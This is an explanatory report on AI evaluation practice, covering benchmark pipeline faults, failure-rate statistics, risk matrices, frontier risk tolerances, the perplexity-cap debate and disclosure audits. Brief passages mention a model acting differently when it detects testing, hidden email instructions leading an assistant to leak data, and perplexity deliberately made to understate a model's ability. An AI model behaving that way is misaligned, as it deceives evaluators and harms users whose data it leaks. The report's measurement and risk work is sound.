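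Berriche and colleagues let Qwen3.6 finish its response, raised the output limit from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,048, and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer. The model's score rose from zero to 85.9%. They made these changes together, so the gain reflects all three, although the stop sequence alone was enough to cause the zero. Anyone who knows the model would be suspicious of a zero, but a fault that lowered a score from 75% to 60% would be much harder to notice.

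A similar error distorted GPT-5.4's score on SecEval, which limits answers to five tokens. The service hosting the model rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code saved the error messages as answers, found stray letters from A to D in them, and produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

**Extraction and scoring.** RedSage-Bench marks each answer under three rules and does not specify which one is official. Primus-Merged, another specialist model, often gives the right letter and then continues in prose. It scores 0.3% if the whole answer has to match the key and 80.0% if only the beginning has to match. Both scores come from the same stored answers, so only the marking can explain the gap.

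A score also depends on how unreadable answers are counted. On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the weakness underlying a software flaw, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Its score is 100% if only readable answers are counted, but 0.2% if all 1,000 questions are. In a test that counts harmful answers, a model that gives many unreadable answers can look safer than it is if the scorer treats them as harmless.

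**Aggregation.** Problems from earlier stages can carry over into the final comparison, where they are harder to see. Under a common procedure, Gemma-4 did slightly better on SecEval (78.3%) than on that task (70.9%). Without that procedure, its scores were 9.5% on SecEval and 100.0% on that task, which wrongly suggests that it was much worse on SecEval.

### What happened to the rankings

The researchers then built their own harness, a program that runs all the benchmarks under consistent settings, without changing the questions or answer keys. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three ranks on at least one of the benchmarks, which made nine of the 10. The old and new rankings had little in common on SecEval, where Spearman's ρ was 0.03, and MMLU-CS, where it was −0.47. Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.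 All four specialist models fell by three to seven places on MMLU-CS. A company choosing a security model from the original table could easily have picked the wrong one.

The average score rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points, so the original pipelines mostly understated what the models could do. An understated score is a particular problem when a developer is testing whether a model could help an attacker, because a broken pipeline can make a capable model look harmless.

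Adding more tasks would not necessarily help. A single underlying dimension accounted for 95.25% of the variation in scores across the 23 tasks, which suggests that most of them separate strong models from weak ones without revealing much about particular skills. Some of this is to be expected with only 10 models of very different sizes. Yet similar tasks can rank the models differently. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both test how well models rate the severity of software flaws, but one reports an average error, where lower is better, and the other converts the error into a percentage, where higher is better. They also take the answer from different parts of the model's response, and their rankings agreed only weakly.

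The largest figures in the audit are maxima, and several come from a single model. Changing the extraction rule changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3 points. When the researchers switched CyberMetric between the random sampling its paper specifies and the default in its code, Primus-Merged gained 40 points, while eight of the other nine models changed by three points or less. Large errors seem to arise mainly when the way a model usually responds doesn't fit an assumption in the code, and this is hard to predict for a new model. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because faults are unusually easy to see there, and they did not test whether other fields have as many.

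### The harness is also a set of choices

Berriche and colleagues do not present their harness as the correct way to run these benchmarks. They identify four of its settings that have defensible alternatives:

- It uses a language model to find and mark answers, instead of each benchmark's own rules.
- It counts unreadable answers as wrong, where some benchmarks leave them out.
- It gives no partial credit for naming a hacker group related to the right one.
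- It marks the text a model writes, where another common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

Switching to probability-based scoring on RedSage-Bench would raise Gemma-4's score by 40.9 points and lower Qwen3.6's by 26.7, so the choice of scoring method favours one of the two models even when the evaluator is trying to be fair.

One reasonable objection to the first choice is that a forgiving marker would hide formatting errors, which are real failures for a company that plans to feed a model's answers straight into another program. The researchers reply that none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test formatting. That settles what these benchmarks should count, but a buyer with such a program may still prefer the stricter score.

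GPT-5.4 marked the answers and was also one of the models under test. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark 437,508 stored answers. The two models agreed on 99.6% of them, and GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own marking. Human annotators also checked 120 deliberately difficult answers and found that GPT-5.4 had marked 113 correctly. The choice of marker therefore seems to matter much less than the other settings.

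Official guidance leaves many of these choices to the evaluator too. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

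The network's guidance recommends that evaluators always mark every model's answers by the same rules, but that they decide whether to use the same prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts suit a test of how well a given prompt works. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to that model, because a poor result could just mean that the prompt did not suit it.

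If evaluators adapt the prompt by trying 20 versions and report the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. The network therefore recommends tuning the prompt on one set of questions and reporting results on another that evaluators have not seen. It describes failure to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also warns that the same model can perform differently when another provider hosts it, and that answers can vary between runs even at "temperature zero", the setting that removes deliberate randomness. Evaluators therefore need to record the provider and the date as well as the model's name.

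### How much a failure rate can vary by chance

Suppose a company runs 200 test conversations with its chatbot and finds a harmful answer in four of them. The observed rate is 2%. If the conversations are a random sample of those customers will have, and none affects another, the company can calculate a range of plausible true rates with the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

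Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of conversations (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The numerator is 0.0296 ± 0.0217 and the denominator is 1.0192, so the interval runs from about 0.8% to 5.0%. "95%" means that if the company repeated the test many times with fresh conversations, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

At 100,000 conversations a month, the interval corresponds to roughly 800 to 5,000 harmful conversations. A company that plans for 2,000, based on the observed 2%, could face more than twice as many. Ten times as much testing would narrow the range, since 40 harmful answers in 2,000 conversations give an interval from 1.5% to 2.7%.

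A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), appears in many textbooks but works badly when failures are rare. Here it gives 0.1% to 3.9%, which understates the upper end. If the company had found no harmful answers, the formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, even though 200 conversations without a harmful answer don't prove that the chatbot never fails.

When a test of n conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small. After 200 conversations with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 harmful conversations a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 conversations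 with no failures.

These calculations account only for chance in the choice of questions. Using more questions narrows the interval, which makes a faulty measurement look more trustworthy without correcting it. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 initially scored zero on 30,000 questions, so the rule of three would put its true score below 0.01%. With the repaired pipeline, it scored 85.9%.

### Related questions and repeated runs

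Test writers often produce several versions of each scenario, which violates the assumption that every conversation is independent. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines, it will probably do so again when only the customer's name and age change, so five versions of that scenario provide less information than five unrelated scenarios.

A standard correction divides the number of conversations by the design effect, 1 + (g − 1)r, where g is the size of each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 200 conversations consist of 40 scenarios with five versions each, and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the test provides about as much information as 67 independent conversations. The observed rate is still 2%, but the interval widens to roughly 0.4% to 8.8%. In practice r has to be estimated from the data, and four failures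 are too few to do that well. The company should at least report how many scenarios produced the failures, because the right response depends on whether all four came from one scenario or each came from a different one.

Repeated runs of the same question also form a group. In NIST's February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

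In the simplest case, with n independent questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is:

B/n + W/(nk)

B measures how much the model's success rate differs from one question to another, and W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same question. More runs of each question shrink only the W term. For benchmark accuracy, the B term disappears because the questions are fixed. A company could run its 200 conversations a thousand times each and learn the chatbot's failure rate on those 200 almost exactly, but still be quite unsure of its failure rate on the next 200.

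The distinction can change the result of a comparison. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model can therefore beat another on a named test even when the results don't support the broader claim that it is better at that kind of problem.

The report recommends the generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other sciences. Its basic form treats the odds of a correct answer as depending on the AI system's ability and the question's difficulty, with the difficulties drawn from a wider population. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it needs more assumptions, which evaluators have to check. It can also separate variation between questions (B) from variation between runs of the same question (W). The tested AI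 systems averaged about 83% on a set of puzzles about tables and on another about logical fallacies, but they answered each table question more consistently from run to run. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a similar model, with a separate term for each prompt because it repeats the same prompts under different conditions.

Repeated runs cost money, but fewer may be enough. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical method that needed five runs per task to track results from 80. The method can also estimate how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt, by treating different wordings as test items.

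Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks and found that only 16% backed their comparisons with a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety. A reader who knows the score and the number of questions can calculate a rough confidence interval with the Wilson formula, but needs the researchers' data to correct for related questions.

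### Why a sound score may not carry over to use

The estimate of 800 to 5,000 harmful conversations assumes that the test resembles real use. Suppose half the 200 test conversations concerned medicines and all four harmful answers came from that half. The failure rate is then 4% for questions about medicines and zero for the rest. If only 5% of real customers ask about medicines, the overall rate is 0.05 × 4%, or 0.2%, which means about 200 harmful conversations a month, far below the bottom of the interval. If 90% of customers ask about them, the figure is 3,600. Test writers have good reason to concentrate on dangerous topics, where the failures are, but they need to know how often each topic comes up in real use to turn the results into a monthly total.

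Even a realistic set of questions can produce a misleading score if the model was trained on them. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, initially for models that handle images as well as text. Secrecy makes a score a more credible measure of ability, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions and finding mistakes like the 60-byte packet.

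Scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison, usually with human performance. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines, the human results against which researchers judge a model's score. It concluded that existing methods lack the rigour and documentation needed to measure differences between human and AI performance reliably, despite frequent claims of "super-human" models.

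A human baseline can mislead if it tests students when the claim is about experts, or if it gives people ten minutes for a problem that professionals would study for a day. The sample may also be too small. If human experts answer 50 questions and get 35 right, their score is 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 56% to 81%, so a model that scores 80% on the same test has not clearly beaten them. The difficulty labels on a test may not apply to models. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, Keller and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and how difficult the questions were for models.

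For many risks, how much a model adds to what a person can do matters more than whether it outperforms a person. Researchers call this added ability "uplift" and measure it by comparing how people do on the same task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. In November 2026, NIST published a draft guide to such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking comments until 22 February.

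A model may also behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested, so good test results do not guarantee the same behaviour in use.

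## How test results become risk ratings

After measuring a failure rate, a company still has to decide how serious the risk is. It can give the risk a rating such as "medium" or "high", estimate the expected loss, or set a rule for what happens when the rate passes a certain level. A poor method can rank the smaller of two risks as the more serious.

### The risk matrix and its known fault

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Staff place each risk in a cell, and the cell determines the rating. Suppose a company's matrix has a boundary between two likelihood bands at 10% a year, and a severity band for losses of $1m to $10m. A risk in that severity band is rated medium if its likelihood is below 10% and high if it is above 10%.

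| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of customer records | 9% | $9m | Medium | $810,000 |
| Pricing error | 11% | $1.1m | High | $121,000 |

Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. The leak's expected loss is more than six times that of the pricing error, yet the pricing error gets the higher rating. This is because the pricing error's slightly higher likelihood puts it in a higher likelihood band, while the leak's much larger loss is still in the same loss band as the pricing error's.

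Narrower bands reduce this error but do not remove it. Two risks with almost the same likelihood can fall on either side of a likelihood edge. If their losses differ but fall in the same severity band, the matrix can give the smaller risk the higher rating. With a band from $1m to $10m, the lower-rated risk can be almost ten times as large as the other. With a band from $1m to $2m, it can be almost twice as large. Risks in the same cell can differ even more. If the upper likelihood band runs from 10% to 50%, a 45% chance of losing $9m gets the same rating as the pricing error, although its expected loss is more than thirty times higher.

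Louis Cox set out the standard critique in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, quotes Cox's minimum requirement, "weak consistency". It requires only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. If the company's matrix also has a "low" category, the requirement does not compare medium with high, so the matrix could meet it and still put the leak in the wrong category. Cox also showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance when the likelier ones tend to be less severe. An AI product that makes many trivial mistakes and a few disastrous ones would fit that pattern.

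Test results are also hard to place in a likelihood band. In the earlier example, four harmful answers in 200 conversations gave a rate of 2% per conversation. At that rate, 100,000 conversations a month would almost certainly produce at least one harmful answer, but a lawsuit over one may be unlikely. The rating therefore depends on which event staff record. A single cell also can't show the estimate's uncertainty range of 0.8% to 5.0%.

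The main argument for keeping matrices is that they help people discuss and rank risks when data are poor. A lawyer, an engineer and a support manager can all place a risk on the grid without estimating its exact probability. If the engineer chooses "rare" and the manager chooses "likely", they can discuss why they disagree. This is a good argument for using a matrix to sort a long list of risks whose sizes differ by factors of hundreds, but a weak one for using it to choose between risks in neighbouring cells, or for continuing to use it after someone has collected real data.

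Enríquez is more critical of matrices. He argues that data scientists have always quantified uncertainty when they train and test models, and that risk managers who impose coloured grids on them are turning the work into a "checklist placebo". He is right that converting a measured rate into a colour loses information. But most of the metrics data scientists use describe the model rather than the damage it does, so a team that knows its model's error rate precisely may still have to guess how severe the damage would be.

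### What the alternatives need

Four other approaches avoid the matrix's bands, but they demand more information.

| Approach | Inputs | What an evaluation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators with trigger thresholds | A measure of danger, a measure of protection, and a threshold for each | Often both measures, but neither threshold |
| Chained probability model | The number of people exposed, the probability of each step towards harm, and the loss | Usually one of the probabilities |
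| Factor framework such as FAIR | How often attackers try, how often they succeed, and the direct and indirect losses | How often attempts succeed |
| Value at risk | The whole range of possible losses over a period, with their probabilities | Part of the estimate of how often losses occur |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pairs a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold. If the company can't achieve that, it should pause development or deployment until it can.

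In the earlier case where all four harmful answers came from the 100 conversations about medicines, the failure rate for those conversations was 4%. The risk indicator is the share of all conversations that concern medicines, and the control indicator is the share of those that the software passes to a pharmacist. If medicines come up in 10% of 100,000 monthly conversations, that failure rate means 400 harmful conversations a month. Passing 90% of the medicine conversations to the pharmacist would leave 40, which is within the limit if the company will accept at most 50.

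The company should set the control threshold higher than that, because four failures in 100 are also consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. At that rate, passing on 90% would leave about 100 harmful conversations a month, and the company would need to pass on 95% to stay near 50. The failure rate and its uncertainty come from the evaluation, the share of questions about medicines comes from the chatbot's logs, and the managers set the limit of 50.

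Sometimes a measurement gives a likelihood directly. Enríquez imagines a dataset of five people with the names removed, and a company that will accept up to a 40% chance that someone identifies a person in it. Sara shares her gender and taste in music with one other person, so anyone who knows both facts has a 50% chance of picking out her record. Peter is the only techno fan, so anyone who knows his taste in music has a 100% chance of picking out his. Both chances exceed the company's limit. But these percentages assume that someone tries to identify Sara or Peter, and the measurement doesn't include how likely that is.

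**Chained models.** A chained model multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to harm. Return to the overall rate of 2%, or 2,000 harmful answers a month. If 5% of the customers who receive one follow the advice, 1% of those are injured, and an injury costs $50,000, the expected loss is:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $50,000 a month

Given the uncertainty in the test result, this estimate ranges from about $20,000 to $125,000. If the share of customers who follow the advice could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the estimate would range from $10,000 to $200,000, even with a failure rate of exactly 2%. The company would learn more by finding out how many customers follow the advice than by running another 2,000 test conversations.

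Each probability also has to apply to the people who reached that step. Customers who ask for a dose in the middle of the night may be unusually likely to act on the answer, so an average across all customers could be too low. For cyberattacks involving a frontier model, an uplift study can help the developer estimate how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success, but it provides little evidence about the other steps.

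**Factor frameworks.** FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) comes from cybersecurity and gives analysts a standard set of factors to estimate. The frequency of losses is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the share that succeed. The size of a loss is its direct cost plus knock-on costs such as fines.

For example, a company might use an AI assistant that reads email, and attackers might hide instructions in messages to make it leak data. If testers find that 3% of attempts succeed and the security team expects 200 attempts a year, the company should expect six leaks a year. If each leak costs $20,000 directly and has a 5% chance of leading to a $500,000 fine, the expected loss is 6 × ($20,000 + $25,000), or $270,000 a year. Staff can then debate each number separately and look for evidence on it. One weakness of this calculation is that attackers will make more attempts once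 they find a method that works, so an estimate based on last year's count will be too low.

Some impacts, such as violations of people's data protection rights, have no obvious price. For these, Enríquez suggests studying how regulators decide on penalties, since regulators will have to estimate the harm anyway. Fines are observable, but they measure the cost to the company rather than the harm to people, so a serious harm that no regulator notices would count as zero.

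**Value at risk.** Banks use value at risk to express the loss they do not expect to exceed, with a stated probability, over a stated period. Enríquez proposes adapting it to AI. In the chatbot example, the expected number of injuries is one a month. If injuries occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of k injuries when the average is λ:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

With λ = 1, the chance of two or fewer injuries is 92% and the chance of three or fewer is 98%. The 95% value at risk is therefore three injuries, or $150,000, three times the expected loss. A company deciding how much to hold in reserve needs the larger figure.

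Value at risk has a serious drawback for catastrophic risks because it doesn't measure the size of losses beyond the chosen probability. If one system has a 4% chance of causing a $10m loss and another has a 4% chance of causing a $1bn loss, and neither can cause any other loss, the 95% value at risk is zero for both. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, is $8m for the first and $800m for the second. But to calculate it, an analyst needs the probability and size of the rarest losses, which are the hardest to learn from a test.

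### How much risk AI developers say they will accept

All these methods end by comparing the estimated risk with the company's risk tolerance. For a frontier developer, a quantified tolerance might be "no more than a one-in-10,000 chance a year that our model contributes to an attack killing over 1,000 people". Stelling and colleagues looked for such statements in the safety frameworks that 12 AI developers published after a 2024 government summit in Seoul. These company policies explain how a developer will identify and control catastrophic risks.

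Researchers from the organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, published in December 2025, ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

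A developer that copied all the best practices found in the group would score 54% overall, with 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still need to be developed. This helps explain the low scores on tolerance, because a company that cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe cannot show that the probability is below a stated limit.

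A developer that doesn't state its risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards determines how much risk remains. Outsiders can't see what that tolerance is or notice if it changes. Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company breaking its own policy.

The grades are based on what companies wrote rather than what they do, and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. They also involve judgement. The criteria follow a risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and Campos is one of the graders, so a developer with a different idea of good practice might reasonably object to the criteria. But the researchers published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, so anyone who disputes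 a grade can check it against the company's text.

Developers revise these frameworks, so the 2025 scores may not describe the current versions. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. California's SB-53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1m for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines give developers a reason to keep the wording vague, because it is easier to prove that a company exceeded a numerical limit than that it accepted a "severe" risk.

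### Can one number serve as a risk indicator?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measurable trigger for the whole industry, arguing for the use of perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. It pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress.

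Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems and behaving well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, over N tokens, then:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics.

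One advantage of loss as an indicator is that evaluators compute it directly from the model's probabilities, so they don't have to extract and mark answers, the stage where many benchmark scores went wrong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined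 measure of ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The risk matrix produces the same kind of reversal, giving the larger risk the lower rating.

The capability scores come from a competitor's internal index, which depends on its own benchmarks and pipelines, but OpenAI's data support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Ivanov found something similar in open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, he reports that capability among models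 with the same perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov doubts he can assume that this carries over to the leading developers, but if it did, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model score worse than its real ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. A less extreme version would be harder to spot. Suppose 1% of tokens contain a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. With natural logarithms, this adds about 0.13 to the loss,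 so a model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 0.89, close to GPT-4's. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could inspect the training code and data, and retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

Honest measurements are also hard to compare. Loss is the average surprise per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. If the total surprise over a passage is 200, the loss is 1.00 with 200 tokens but 0.80 with 250. Kaplan notes that each laboratory also uses its own test data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. A shared dataset, scored per character instead of per token, would solve much of this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily.

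The remaining objection is that developers under a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Developers could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues raise this second problem but still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay would provide more time and others could improve the standard later.

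The companies disagree less than some headlines suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the laboratories to check the figures.

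Loss and capability scores are risk indicators, while tests of monitoring can serve as control indicators. Pachocki's limits would hold until developers' ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". That milestone needs a measurement, as the stopping point does, so that developers can tell when to continue.

Loss could still be one of several triggers for testing a model more thoroughly before using it. Kaplan thinks it tends to indicate the least a model can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a good reason to test further, but a high loss is no evidence that the model is safe. Neither loss nor a capability score gives the probability of harm, so a developer cannot compare either directly with its risk tolerance.

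## What audits of published evaluation results have found

Companies that develop AI models publish many of their evaluation results in documents called model cards, system cards or model reports. Disclosure audits check whether these documents include the details an outsider would need to verify the results. Auditors have repeatedly found that necessary details are missing, but they have learned much less about how many results are wrong.

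Suppose the shop with the refund assistant announces that the assistant is "97% accurate on refund policy". If the shop doesn't say how many questions it asked, a detail is missing, but the testing may still have been excellent. If it only asked about opening hours, the claim is unsupported, because no score on those questions could establish it. If the assistant gets one refund question in five wrong, the claim is false. An unsupported claim can still be true, because the assistant may be very good even if the test was useless. Disclosure audits mostly count missing details. Showing that a claim is false usually requires repeating the test or recalculating the result, and auditors often lack the material to do either.

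### Audits of single claims

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) examined whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. The audit applied a six-field rubric to 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context of the evaluation.

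Some of these problems are easier to fix than others. A developer can easily replace "more robust" with a defined measure, and can publish a prompt in an afternoon. Giving outsiders access to a private set of questions or an unreleased version of a model is much harder.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the sample is small. If 13 of the 61 claims were verifiable, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 13% to 33%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because claims from the same document tend to share its strengths and faults. There are nearly four claims per document, so if claims within a document had a correlation of 0.3, the 61 claims would give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 11% to 38%. The audit is good evidence that outsiders can't verify most claims of this kind, but it can't establish the percentage precisely.

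A larger audit at the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, graded how well developers and evaluators had supported 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the other 41.8% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

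Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims. The standard formula for 412 independent claims gives almost exactly the same interval, so Mahule's probably doesn't account for many of the claims coming from the same documents.

The 21% and the 38% measure different things. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could check a claim, while Mahule asked how much support it had. If a developer describes a test in detail but keeps the questions private, a claim can be well supported but impossible to check. The samples also differ, because Mahule's includes reports from HELM, an outside evaluator that exists to publish comparable results, and these may have raised the average.

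The share of claims an audit reports as supported also depends on whether the auditor includes partly supported claims. Including them would raise Mahule's figure from 38% to 80%.

The weak result for safety claims fits the argument in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce, a pattern the paper calls an "evidential inversion". Researchers can usually obtain the code, model and test set for an ordinary image-recognition result, but they may get only a paragraph of prose for a claim that experts found a model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues rated the types of claim themselves rather than counting documents, so Mahule's percentages are useful independent support for their argument.

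Part of the gap arises because safety claims depend on more than test results. A developer can support the claim that a model scored 80% by publishing the test, but the claim that the model is safe enough to release also requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no test can supply. Safety claims would therefore tend to look less well supported even if developers reported every test with equal care.

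### Audits of whole reports

Checking individual claims can't reveal which subjects a developer has left out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues looked for these omissions in 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and also examined 248 later sources, mostly by outside researchers.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the material on seven subjects. A report received 0 for a subject it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand or reproduce the evaluation. The scale was slightly different for costs. Two people independently scored 390 items. Their scores matched 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time.

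| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation (of 186) |
|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Privacy | 83% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 92% |

Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 out of 3, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality because a developer's release report received a zero for every subject it left out. The researchers searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of bias was scored on bias and did not receive a zero for ignoring energy use. The study's published counts imply that removing the developers' zeros would raise their average to about 1.8. Developers who report on a subject therefore tend to give a result but say little about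 their method, whereas outside researchers usually explain what they did.

Outside researchers can't fill every gap. They can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Reporting on environmental impact declined after the third quarter of 2023, even though developers had already shown they could provide this information. Meta described its bias testing in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study. The trend is uneven, however, as the average score for new releases rose from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third, when the study's data end.

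Reuel and colleagues also interviewed 10 people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that evaluations of social impact often run only if they help a product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. Another said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing. These accounts suggest that some omissions are deliberate. Others have technical causes, since interviewees said that good methods for measuring several of these impacts don't exist yet.

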